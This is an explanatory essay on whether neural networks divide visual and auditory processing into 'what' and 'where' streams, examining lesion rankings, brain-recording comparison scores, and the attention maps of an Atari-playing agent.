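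They conclude that perception and action can take on distinct roles in time without recurrence (connections that run backwards or in loops). The EEG result supports this only in part. Their network passes each image forward once, so it has no second phase in which the ventral features become active again. The comparison can show that those features resemble brain activity at two different times, but it doesn't explain why the brain's ventral-like signal returns.

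### How a ranking can turn a gradient into two groups

Ranking units by task and silencing the top of each list can produce a double dissociation even if the units don't form two groups. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and each makes a contribution of between 0 and 1 to naming and another to grasping. The contributions to each task add up to 50. We can compare three arrangements:

- In the grouped layer, 50 units contribute 1 to naming and 0 to grasping, and the other 50 do the reverse.
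- In the graded layer, the contributions to naming are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each unit's contribution to grasping is 1 minus its contribution to naming.
- In the unrelated layer, both contributions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a unit's contribution to one task has no connection with its contribution to the other.

In the graded layer, the 20 units that contribute most to naming contribute 0.9 each on average, so silencing them removes 18 out of 50, or 36%. They contribute 0.1 each to grasping, so silencing them removes 2 out of 50, or 4%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

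| Layer | Silence top 20: naming lost | Silence top 20: grasping lost | Silence top 50: naming lost | Silence top 50: grasping lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Graded | 36% | 4% | 75% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 36% | 20% | 75% | 50% |

Silencing the top grasping units gives the same figures with the tasks reversed, so all three layers show a double dissociation. With the top 20 naming units silenced, the grouped and graded layers look almost the same. Even the unrelated layer loses nearly twice as much naming as grasping, although its units are not organised by task.

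Silencing half the layer makes the difference clear because it includes the middle-ranked units. Plotting each unit's two contributions also shows the difference, without any lesions. The grouped layer forms two clumps, the graded layer forms a line, and the unrelated layer fills a square. In real networks, units' contributions rarely just add up, but lesioning only the top-ranked units leaves the same uncertainty about which kind of layer it is.

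Some results suggest gradients. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* (2025) uses networks that predict human brain recordings and behaviour, and finds a continuous, distributed organisation instead of stream-like groups. Reza and colleagues' finding that selectivity grows gradually with depth could fit either gradients or groups, because a layer can become more selective on average whether or not it splits into groups.

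The choice of cutoff can also change how divided a network appears. A sizeable minority of the units in Bakhtiari and colleagues' single-branch video network matched a dorsal area of the mouse brain better than a ventral one. The slides of *BIRS talk January 2022* (2022) describe the single-pathway network as having "some dorsal-like units, but not many". Both descriptions could be fair, since a unit may match the dorsal area slightly better than the ventral one without matching it closely.

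### Networks trained only to locate

If identity and location were naturally handled by separate systems, a network trained only on location would be unlikely to represent identity. Models of hearing provide a test, because researchers still debate whether the auditory cortex has separate "what" and "where" pathways.

*Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations* (2025) describes a network trained only to locate sounds from two channels of audio, like a pair of ears. The training set contained six types of sound, from 394 locations and at three levels of loudness. Activity in the middle layer nevertheless formed six well-separated clusters, one for each type of sound. In the last layer, the clusters were arranged so that types with similar frequencies were close together.

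The network's activity didn't cluster by loudness as it did by sound type, which makes it less likely that the sound-type clusters were just carried over from the input. Testing an untrained network with the same design would be a better check, because the six types differ so much in frequency that even random weights might keep them apart.

There is a plausible reason why locating a sound requires some knowledge of what it is. Comparing the two ears helps to tell left from right but is less useful for telling up from down or front from back. For those, listeners also rely on the way the outer ear strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, depending on the sound's direction. In decibels, for each frequency,

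level at the eardrum = level of the source + effect of the ear

Suppose the level at one frequency is 40. The source might have had a level of 50 and the ear removed 10, or it might have had a level of 45 and the ear removed 5. The two amounts removed correspond to different directions. A listener who recognises the type of sound knows roughly its usual balance of frequencies and can work out which is more likely. Loudness matters much less, because making a sound louder raises the level at every frequency by the same amount and leaves the balance unchanged.

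*What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2026) extends these findings to voice type, reverberation and fine detail in the frequencies. A manifold here is the set of activity patterns that one category produces as everything else about it varies. Two manifolds are untangled if a simple boundary can separate them. Networks trained only on "where" learned untangled manifolds for "what", and the distances between both sound and location manifolds were consistent with human behaviour.

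A network can have untangled manifolds without separating "what" from "where". In the additive formula from the opening section, sound types form clusters whenever the shifts for type are large compared with the shifts for location, but they can also form clusters when type and location interact. Chen and colleagues found that the "what" affected how the network arranged the "where". Locations formed an orderly map only when the sounds contained location cues that were themselves in spatial order. A purely additive code would arrange locations the same way for every sound, so if this dependence holds within a single network, that network's code is at least partly conjunctive.

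Forming an orderly spatial map did not improve localisation in the 2025 model, and Chen and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy in both networks and human listeners. An orderly "where" layer may still appeal to researchers who want to interpret a network.

Vision networks show similar mixing. Han and Sereno trained one network only to identify objects and another only to report their location and orientation. Each picture showed a T-shirt, trousers and a shoe combined into one object, in one of nine locations and one of four orientations. The identification network had to classify the parts as in their normal order or scrambled. The two networks were not connected, so no information could pass between them.

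Han and Sereno then trained probes on the second-to-last layer. They could decode spatial information from the identification network and identity from the spatial network. Each network's task seemed to affect which information it retained. The identification network kept more information about orientation than about location, perhaps because orientation helps to show whether the parts are in order. The spatial network kept more about whether the whole object was scrambled than about whether the shoe was a sandal or a closed shoe. Finding the object's orientation depends on how its parts are arranged, and the type of shoe is little help.

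*Challenging the Classical View* reports the same effect with faces. Networks trained to recognise facial expressions also came to represent identity, and vice versa. Untrained networks did not get better at either from layer to layer, so the improvement in the trained ones came from training.

Decoding an object's identity from a layer with a probe is weak evidence for a "what" system, because a probe can also decode identity from a network trained for "where".

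### The effect of two labelled tasks

The experiments that did find a division share a limitation. Scholte, Dobs, Reza and their colleagues all trained their networks with labels for two tasks, so the training objective already contained the two categories the researchers later looked for.

Labels can encourage a division in a simple way. Near the end of the network, each unit feeds the outputs for both tasks through weights that start at random. By chance, one unit will have larger weights to the naming outputs and another to the grasping outputs. The correction that a unit receives from a task is proportional to its weights to that task's outputs:

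correction to unit j from naming = sum over the naming outputs of (error × weight from unit j)

A unit with larger naming weights therefore receives stronger corrections from naming errors. These corrections make it more useful for naming, which tends to increase those weights further. A small early difference can grow into a specialisation, as with the competing experts of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto.

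Separate labels are not enough, though; the tasks must also make different demands. Scholte and colleagues' related tasks had separate labels, yet the network still shared its units at every depth. It is unclear whether identity and location differ enough for a network to separate them, and whether it would do so if the training objective did not specify them.

A control with shuffled labels could answer part of this. In the ordinary version, a network sees the twelve scenes from the opening section, with three shapes in four positions, and has one output for the shape and another for the position. The control would place the same scenes at random in a table with three rows and four columns, and train a second network to output each scene's row and column. The images, the number of outputs and the number of possible answers stay the same, but a row no longer corresponds to a shape or a column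 to a position. If the units divide just as sharply between rows and columns, the division comes from having two labels. If they divide only in the ordinary version, something about shape and position favours it. The shuffled task is harder, so the comparison is fair only if both networks reach the same accuracy.

Testing whether a network divides spontaneously requires a training objective that doesn't specify two tasks. The closest existing result comes from a single-branch network that Bakhtiari and colleagues trained to predict video. The network matched the dorsal areas only weakly, which counts against spontaneous division, though the study was more about motion than location.

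A decisive version would train an undivided network to choose a single action that depends on both identity and location, such as moving towards a circle and away from a triangle. The researchers would group the units by their connections, before looking at what any unit responds to, and then silence each group in turn on new images. If "what" and "where" are separate, silencing one group should make the network approach triangles while still steering accurately, and silencing the other should make it steer badly while still treating circles and triangles differently. Silencing random groups of the same size should produce neither pattern, and neither should silencing groups found by the same method in a network trained on shuffled labels.

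## Comparisons between networks and brain recordings

Researchers can also look for the two streams by comparing a network's activity with brain recordings. If one part of the network resembles the ventral stream and another resembles the dorsal stream, the network may divide its processing in a similar way. The strength of this evidence depends on what the comparison measures.

### Two ways to score a network

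Many of the human recordings come from fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. People look at pictures in the scanner, and researchers later give the same pictures to a network.

Representational similarity analysis, which Bakhtiari and colleagues used with mice, measures how far apart a network's activation patterns are for each pair of pictures, does the same for the voxels in a brain area, and correlates the two lists of distances.

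Linear prediction works on one voxel at a time:

1. Using most of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the network's units that comes closest to the voxel's responses.
2. Use the same weights to predict the voxel's responses to the remaining pictures.
3. Correlate the predictions with the real responses.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel's response varies when the person sees the same picture again. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could get, and often report a network's score as a share of it. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) reports scores of about 65% of the ceiling in four human brain areas known for their responses to faces, bodies, words and places.

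Some networks were trained from scratch to predict the voxels, with no other task. For the people whose scans were used in training, they predicted the voxels about as well as a network trained to classify a million photographs. So we can't infer from a network's score what it was trained to do, let alone what the brain area is for.

### Why rotation doesn't change the scores

Suppose a network has one unit for shape (0 for a circle, 5 for a triangle) and one for position (0 for left, 5 for right). A second network holds the same information, but with the activity rotated:

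first rotated unit = 0.8 × shape − 0.6 × position

second rotated unit = 0.6 × shape + 0.8 × position

To keep the example small, the brain area has a single voxel, which responds with 2 × shape + position.

| Scene | Shape unit | Position unit | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit | Voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, right | 0 | 5 | −3 | 4 | 5 |
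| Triangle, left | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Triangle, right | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

In the original network, the circle on the left and the circle on the right are 5 apart. In the rotated network, their distance is √(3² + 4²), which is also 5. The other five distances stay the same too, so the similarity score is 0.32 for both networks.

A linear model can predict the voxel perfectly from either network, using weights of 2 and 1 for the original and 1 and 2 for the rotated one. For the triangle on the right, for example, the rotated network gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. Many studies also penalise the sum of the squared weights, but that doesn't distinguish the networks here, since 2² + 1² and 1² + 2² are both 5.

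The original network has a "what" unit and a "where" unit, while each unit in the rotated network responds to both shape and position. Neither score distinguishes the two networks. The rotation preserves separation by direction. Changing the shape moves the rotated activity by (4, 3), and changing the position moves it in a perpendicular direction, by (−3, 4). Lindsey and Issa measure this kind of separation directly, in both monkeys and networks.

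The similarity result is exact for ordinary distances, but some studies compare patterns by correlation, and a rotation can change the correlations somewhat. Unpenalised linear prediction gives the same result after a rotation or any other reversible linear mixing of the units, including mixing that makes the two directions nearly parallel.

Researchers can still detect a division between branches by scoring each branch separately, because each score then uses units from only one branch. But they can't tell from these scores how the units within a branch differ in function.

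### Goals or inputs

Choi and colleagues scored each branch of a model built with separate "what" and "where" branches. The branches had nearly the same layers but differed in their inputs and training tasks. The "where" branch received a wide, coarse view of the scene and learned to predict where people look, while the "what" branch received a narrow, detailed view and learned to name objects. The "where" branch also chose where the model looked next, which affected the input to the "what" branch.

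The brain data came from 11 people who watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner and could move their eyes freely. Choi and colleagues fitted the weights on 81% of the data and tested them on the rest. For each voxel, they then calculated the relative performance of the "where" branch:

p = r²(where) / (r²(where) + r²(what))

Each r is the correlation between a branch's predictions and the real responses. A value above 0.5 means the "where" branch predicted the voxel better. It generally did so in the dorsal stream, while the "what" branch did better in the ventral stream.

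To find out why, Choi and colleagues trained two more branches with the pairings swapped, so that one predicted gaze from the narrow view and the other named objects from the wide view. Branches that differed only in their view didn't reproduce the division between the streams. Those that differed only in their goal reproduced it fairly well, and the division was clearest when branches differed in both. The researchers concluded that the goals mattered more than the views.

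The differences were small, though. Correlations for whole brain regions reached at most about 0.3, and the average gap between the two branches was at most about 0.05. That average also doesn't show which branch was ahead, so it could be high even if one branch performed better in every region and there was no division of labor between them. The plots of individual regions are better evidence of a division, because they show dorsal and ventral regions on opposite sides of the line of equal performance.

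The "where" branch's goal, predicting gaze, isn't purely spatial either. People tend to look at particular things, such as faces, so predicting their gaze requires some information about identity. The branch had also learned to recognise objects before it learned to predict gaze. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two deeper single-path networks, predicted the dorsal regions about as well as the "where" branch.

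Other comparisons suggest that goals matter. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (2021) compared networks trained on many tasks with human brain scans. Networks trained on tasks about the three-dimensional layout of a scene best matched the dorsal stream, while those trained on tasks about meaning best matched the ventral stream. *STSBench* (2026) describes work by Mineault and colleagues, who compared a network trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate its own motion through a scene, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. Researchers who agree that the dorsal stream has its own goal therefore still disagree about what that goal is.

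### One objective and a pressure on layout

Finzi, Margalit and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*. They compared models with a large fMRI dataset and found that models trained for the behaviours usually assigned to each stream poorly captured the brain's responses and organisation. A model with a single objective better predicted the responses, the layout of the streams, and their differences in function.

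Their model is a topographic network, in which every unit has a place on a simulated sheet of cortex. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*. Training tries to reduce

loss = task loss + weight × spatial loss

The task loss is low when the network learns useful representations, and the spatial loss is low when neighbouring units respond alike. The spatial loss stands in for a penalty on long connections, since a brain can use less wiring by keeping similar neurons close together. *Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task capture the functional organization*, an earlier account of the streams work, reports that the match to the brain was best when the task needed no labels and the spatial loss had a suitable weight.

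This agrees with the simulations of Bowers and Bullinaria described earlier, in which modules appeared only when connection length was limited. A topographic network also partly avoids the rotation problem. Its units have fixed positions, so mixing distant units would generally disturb the map, even if the similarity score stayed the same. But the designer built in the pressure that organises the map, so the result may not apply to ordinary image networks.

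The two accounts could both be right. Choi and colleagues started with two branches and asked what would make them differ as the brain's streams do. They showed that different goals can produce this difference, but not that different goals are necessary, because they didn't test a single network with a pressure on its layout. Finzi and colleagues tested such a network and found that streams developed with only one goal. The brain's streams could therefore develop under one general objective and still serve different behaviours afterwards.

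The harder conflict is over how well networks with separate goals fit the brain. Some of it may come from the measures. The ratio p compares two branches, so it can be high even when both predict badly. Correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 give a p of 0.69, and so do correlations of 0.06 and 0.04. The choice of tasks matters too, because "models trained for dorsal behaviour" could mean many things. Viewing conditions may also contribute, since a branch that predicts gaze has an advantage when people are moving their eyes around a film. *3D View Prediction Models of the Dorsal Visual Stream* (2023) notes that in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a standard set of scans for this kind of work, people kept their eyes on the centre of still photographs. The obvious next step is to test both kinds of model on the same film and photographs, with the same score.

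### A score that depends on the units

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) asked why networks trained only to classify photographs seem to match all the visual streams about equally well. They suspected that the usual scores miss real differences because they ignore rotations of the representation's axes, so they developed a score that is sensitive to those rotations.

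They used scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and divided the high-level visual cortex into ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. The lateral stream is close to the third pathway, for perceiving other people, that Pitcher and Ungerleider proposed. The method, called sparse component alignment, has four steps:

1. Describe the voxels' responses as a combination of 20 components, using no negative numbers.
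2. For each pair of pictures, write 1 if the same component responds most strongly to both, and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this 50 times, because the result varies from run to run, and average the tables.
4. Make the same kind of table for a network and correlate it with the brain's.

The score is sensitive to rotation because negative numbers aren't allowed. In the example above, one of the rotated units has an activation of −3, so the rotated activity can't be broken down into the same components. In simulations, the new score fell as Marvi and colleagues rotated the data further, while the score from representational similarity analysis stayed high.

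The components in the ventral stream responded to faces, bodies, scenes, food and text, while those in the lateral stream responded to things like group interactions and hand actions. The dorsal components were harder to interpret, though some seemed to respond to scenes and implied motion. None of them is a simple code for position.

These are the scores for AlexNet after training on photographs:

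| Method | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Representational similarity | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The network fits the dorsal stream better than the ventral or lateral stream when fit is measured by linear prediction. When sparse component alignment is used instead, the network fits the ventral stream about three times as well as the dorsal, and its dorsal and lateral scores are close to those of an untrained network. The other trained networks, including some that learned without labels, show a similar pattern.

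This is good evidence that the choice of score can reverse the answer. It is weaker evidence that rotation explains the whole difference, because representational similarity analysis is also unaffected by rotation, or nearly so, and it already favoured the ventral stream. When Marvi and colleagues paired components of the brain and network one by one, a method that also depends on the units, they found only a modest match in all three streams. Still photographs also don't engage areas that deal with motion and action well, and the networks had trained only on still photographs. Networks trained on video might do better.

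### Spatial training and the ventral stream

If the ventral stream is for "what", networks trained on "what" should match it better than networks trained on "where". *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with up to 100 million computer-generated images. Each image showed one object from one of 117 categories, in a random position and pose on a random background. The researchers kept the images and architecture the same and changed only what the network had to report.

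The figures come from Brain-Score, a public platform that rates networks by how well they linearly predict brain recordings from primates. Each figure is an average over four areas of the ventral stream, from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex.

| Training | Outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the object | 1 | 0.399 |
| Object category | 117 | 0.412 |
| All spatial and object tasks together | over 600 | 0.411 |

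A network trained to report a single number, the object's distance, therefore scored 97% as high as one trained to name the object. This may be partly because the ventral stream itself carries position information. The networks had also become similar to one another in all but the last few layers. Centred kernel alignment, the measure of that similarity, also ignores rotation, so the networks could still differ in what their individual units do.

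Xie and colleagues suggest that a network learns about whatever varies in its training images, even if the task doesn't require it. To test this, they trained networks to estimate spatial properties of objects in images with either one category of object or many. A probe could read the category better from the middle layers of the networks that had seen many categories. Similarly, when they varied position more and trained networks on a different task, the middle layers held more position information. But the networks trained to name objects also discarded more of that information in their last two layers.

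The two kinds of network may not score equally on every test. On five further sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, the spatial networks did significantly worse than the object networks on two and better on one. They were also worse at predicting primates' behaviour, though that test involved categorising objects, which favours the object networks. Even so, a good match to the ventral stream is weak evidence that a network is a "what" system.

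### Whether a good score implies a shared mechanism

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) raises the broader objection that a network could predict a brain area without sharing its mechanism. Similarly, a digital clock can predict a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in entirely different ways.

They support this with an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects. The patch's location depended on the object's category, so a network could learn to name the object from the patch alone. With some placements, this network matched the monkey inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, according to representational similarity analysis. These placements put the patches for two categories far apart when the monkey's responses to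 those categories were very different. The similarity score did not reveal that the network was identifying objects by the patch's location. Linear prediction scores also rose sharply when the test pictures contained the patches, wherever the patches were.

Scores can also be high for reasons that have little to do with vision. Networks whose activity varies along more independent directions tend to predict brains better, perhaps because the weighted sum then has more distinct signals to combine. Even untrained networks often do fairly well, though training helps. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. But the trained networks all predicted the human inferior temporal cortex despite their diverse designs, so the scores gave little reason to prefer one design over another.

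The benchmarks have practical weaknesses too. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score's rating for the inferior temporal cortex relied on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with 0.245. In one of the main image sets, the experimenters had systematically varied the objects' position, size and orientation. These data could help show how a network and a monkey each handle position, but Brain-Score averaged over all the variations to give a single number.

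The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) objected that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing better ones, and that testing models on one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They defended public benchmarks and described plans to add new kinds of comparison. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that one network's failure does not count against networks in general. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) accepted that networks often fail to reproduce known facts about perception, but proposed fixing this with tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions.

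These are reasonable defences of using networks to study vision, and Bowers and colleagues also want better networks rather than none. But a network can be the best available predictor and still work differently from the brain, so the point about the clocks still stands. A more informative test would be to show the same objects at different positions, measure separately how shape, position and their interaction change the activity in each brain area and each network layer, and check whether the network and the brain change in the same way. A network that relied on a patch of pixels should fail that test when the experimenter moved the object but not the patch.

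## An Atari agent that asks "what" and "where"

Comparisons with brain recordings give only indirect evidence of how a network handles "what" and "where". Researchers can also design a network so that they can calculate how much it relies on each. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) does this with an agent that plays Atari games, and reports that the agent learned to query separately about content and location. The agent's game-playing is now mainly of historical interest, but its formulas are simple enough that we can work out what that claim means.

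### How the agent looks at the screen

The agent has two main parts. A vision network processes the picture, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, chooses the actions. The recurrent network never receives the picture directly. It gets only what it retrieves through attention, in these steps:

1. The vision network turns the current frame, together with its memory of earlier frames, into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers, of which 8 serve as its key and 120 as its value.
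2. The agent attaches the same 64 numbers to both the key and the value. These depend only on the cell's place in the grid.
3. The recurrent network uses its state from the previous step to produce four queries. Each query has 72 numbers, 8 to match the content part of a key and 64 to match the spatial part.
4. For each query, the agent multiplies the query and each cell's key entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives every cell a score.
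5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1: attention to a cell = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all cells.
6. The answer to the query is the average of all the values, weighted by attention. The four answers go to the recurrent network, which chooses an action.

The 64 spatial numbers come from fixed waves across the screen. For example, one type is

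cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w)

where i and j are the cell's row and column, h and w are the height and width of the grid, and u and v set how quickly the waves rise and fall. Training can't change these numbers. The agent needs them because an average doesn't record which cells its ingredients came from. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a reimplementation of the agent, points out that they supply absolute position without any extra learned weights.

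Mott and colleagues had two kinds of query in mind. The first locates something, such as an enemy. It uses the query's 8 content numbers and sets the other 64, which are spatial, to zero. The enemy's location is then in the spatial part of the answer. The second identifies what is in a given place, such as the top left corner. It uses the spatial numbers and sets the content numbers to zero, and the result is in the content part of the answer. A query can also combine the two, for instance to find enemies in the top left corner.

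The names are a little confusing, because the agent uses a "what" query, which selects by content, to find where something is. Mott and colleagues later classify queries as "what" or "where" by how each query selects a cell. They don't measure which part of the answer the agent then uses.

Attention can also solve the two-object problem described earlier by letting the agent read one object at a time. But if a query puts half its weight on a triangle and half on a circle, the answer contains the average of their features and the average of their locations. As long as the features don't depend on location, swapping the two shapes wouldn't change the answer. So the agent has to attend narrowly, or use different queries for different objects, to keep track of both.

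### Measuring "what" against "where"

Because a score is a sum of products, it splits exactly into two terms:

what = sum over the 8 content channels of (query × key)

where = sum over the 64 spatial channels of (query × key)

score = what + where

Mott and colleagues use these terms to colour a map of the screen. For each cell, they calculate what − where, cap the difference at log 10 (about 2.3) in either direction, and multiply it by the cell's attention weight. Positive results are red, for "what", negative ones are blue, for "where", and results near zero are white. The cap is based on the exponentials in softmax, since a difference of log 10 makes one term's exponential ten times the other's. They cap the difference because it is often much larger than this, and such large differences hardly matter after softmax.

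Mott and colleagues' main illustration uses ten frames from Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars, to show three of the four heads (a head is one query with its attention map). The first head scans the horizon for cars and then tracks them, as its colour changes from mixed to "what". The second attends to the area just ahead of the player's car and is mostly "where". They call it a trip wire because the agent can react when something crosses that area. The third follows the player's car and the score display and is mostly "what".

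The designers built in separate kinds of channel for "what" and "where", which is why each score can be split into a "what" term and a "where" term. The agent learned how strongly each query uses each kind of channel at each moment. It could have learned to rely on content alone, or to use the same mixture in every head, so the division of labour between heads could still be a product of training.

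But the evidence for that division is thin. Mott and colleagues trained agents on 57 games, but they show the coloured maps only for one short sequence and some videos, and they don't count how often heads specialise. Even four random queries would balance the two terms somewhat differently, so a comparison with an untrained agent would help.

### Why the colours can mislead

The colour map also has a flaw that follows from its formulas. Suppose the screen has only two cells, with these terms:

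| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| What | 5 | 5 |
| Where | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 5 | 7 |
| Attention | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| What − where | 5 | 3 |
| Difference after the cap | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Before multiplying by attention, the map labels both cells "what" at the maximum value. Yet the agent's preference for cell B comes entirely from the "where" term. If we delete the "what" term, the scores become 0 and 2, and attention is still 0.12 and 0.88. If we delete the "where" term instead, both scores are 5 and attention splits evenly.

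The flaw arises because softmax depends only on the differences between the cells' scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out. But the colour depends on the size of each term, including any amount shared by all cells. If the "what" term were −5 in both cells, attention would be unchanged but both cells would be blue.

Such a constant could easily arise. Suppose one content channel has an average activation of 0.5 across the screen, and a query gives it a weight of 10. That adds 5 to the average "what" term. Since the constant doesn't affect attention, errors in attention produce no training signal to remove it. Mott and colleagues don't report the average size of the two terms, so it is unclear how much such constants affect their maps.

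We can fix this by subtracting each term's average over all cells and then comparing the terms' absolute values. In the example, the "what" term becomes 0 in both cells, and the "where" term becomes −1 in cell A and 1 in cell B. In both cells, the absolute values are 0 for "what" and 1 for "where", so "where" correctly accounts for the whole preference. If we kept the signs, what − where would equal 1 in cell A, which would still colour that cell faint red.

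Even the repaired measure can be ambiguous with more than two cells. Suppose three cells have "what" terms of 3, 0 and 3 and "where" terms of 0, 0 and −20. The first cell gets about 95% of the attention. It beats the second because of its content and the third because of its location, so neither label is right for the cell as a whole. The exact statement is about pairs of cells:

log(attention to A / attention to B) = (what in A − what in B) + (where in A − where in B)

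Researchers who study attention in language models face a similar problem. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* breaks attention scores into contributions from pairs of learned features, one in the query and one in the key. It suggests that most pairs probably add noise to the scores without meaningfully changing the attention pattern after softmax. A pair can therefore contribute a lot to a score but have little effect on attention.

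White areas are ambiguous too. Mott and colleagues read them as places where the two terms are balanced, but the map multiplies the difference between the terms by attention, so a cell with almost no attention is also white. A value of 0.23 is ambiguous for the same reason, since it can come from the maximum "what" difference with an attention of 0.1 or from a difference of 0.23 with full attention.

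Another problem is that the content channels can carry information about position. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their vision network may be able to encode position, though they expect this ability to be limited. Networks of this kind usually fill the area beyond the edge of the picture with zeros, so cells at the edge receive different input from cells in the middle. The vision network's recurrent layer can then pass this information inwards by one cell per step, so in a grid 20 cells wide it could reach the middle in about ten steps.

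Objects in the games can also indicate position. A score display stays in one place, so a query can find that place by matching digits. The third Enduro head may do this when it attends to the score, and the map would label it "what" whether or not it does. A "where" label is more reliable because the spatial channels are the same in every frame and can't carry information about objects. But the query that uses them comes from the recurrent network, which has already received information about objects, so a trip wire can move with the player's car.

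### Scores and experiments on the agent

Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two agents that lacked the attention system. On their scoring scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a human player.

| Agent | Median over 57 games | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| Recurrent baseline | 45.0% | 1222.0% |

The attention system therefore didn't prevent good play, which matters because designers may have to give up performance to make a network easier to interpret. But the medians hide the agent's scores of below 10% on 11 of the games, including Battle Zone, where it reached 2.1% and the feedforward baseline reached 151.9%. DeepMind (2020) later illustrated this problem with medians using an imaginary agent that scores zero on eight of twenty tasks but has a median of 200%. Other agents soon overtook the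 attention agent's scores, and *Never Give Up* reports a median of 1344.0%.

To test whether changing the queries helped, Mott and colleagues trained a version whose queries stayed the same throughout play. Its median score across seven games was about 275%, compared with 541.1% for the full agent. But in Enduro, the game used to illustrate "what" and "where", the two agents scored 274.8% and 274.7%, so a high score there didn't require the first head's change from mixed to "what". The baselines without attention also scored about 275% in Enduro, so the game may have a ceiling that hides any benefit.

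A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, questioned what this comparison showed (NeurIPS, 2019). The full agent's queries reflect its wider knowledge of the game, but they also change over time, and either could explain the improvement. The reviewer suggested a control whose attention changes with time but ignores the state of the game. The meta-reviewer asked Mott and colleagues to add some of the suggested experiments.

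The same reviewer found another experiment extremely convincing. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, the researchers pasted a fish into the picture at a time and place where none appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish was only in the picture, not in the game. The agent turned away, then turned back and fired again.

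This is good evidence that the agent was responding to what was on the screen instead of repeating a memorised sequence. It doesn't show whether the agent found the fish by its appearance or its location, and an agent without attention might also have reacted to it. Seaquest is also an awkward choice, because the version with unchanging queries scored 1435.9% there and the full agent only 28.2%. The paper's main results give the full agent 546.5% on this game, so its performance varied widely.

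Another experiment tested whether the bright parts of the attention maps contain the information the agent uses. For each query, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest. This could delete most of the attention. If one cell had a weight of 0.1 and the other 539 shared the rest equally, all 539 would fall below the cutoff, removing 90% of the total. The agent still kept 88% of its usual score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The uncertainties were 11 to 29 points, so a modest loss is possible, but the agent didn't depend much on the weak weights.

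None of these experiments tests the division between "what" and "where". A direct test would replace one head's "where" term with its average over the screen, recalculate the attention and let the agent continue playing, then do the same with the "what" term in a second run. If the colours are right, removing "where" should move the trip-wire head's attention off its place on the road, while removing "what" should leave it there. The head that tracks cars should show the opposite pattern. Together, these results would be a double dissociation. The two runs would also show which term matters for the score.

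Mott and colleagues report no such test in their June 2019 preprint, and no reviewer asked for one in the published reviews. Their conference abstract repeats the claim that the model learns to query separately about "where" and "what".

### Whether attention explains a decision

Dividing attention perfectly into "what" and "where" would explain where the agent looks, but not necessarily why it acts as it does. Language researchers were arguing over a similar question in 2019. Many had used attention weights to show which words were responsible for a network's decision, usually by highlighting those words.

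Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if attention explains a decision, the words with the most attention should also be the most important by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed or how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word. On movie reviews, the correlation between the attention and sensitivity rankings was only about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

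Jain and Wallace also expected a different pattern of attention to produce a different decision. For one negative review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the output at 0.01, which still meant negative. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. In most of their tests, very different attention could lead to the same answer. Exceptions included medical notes in which a few words clearly indicated diabetes.

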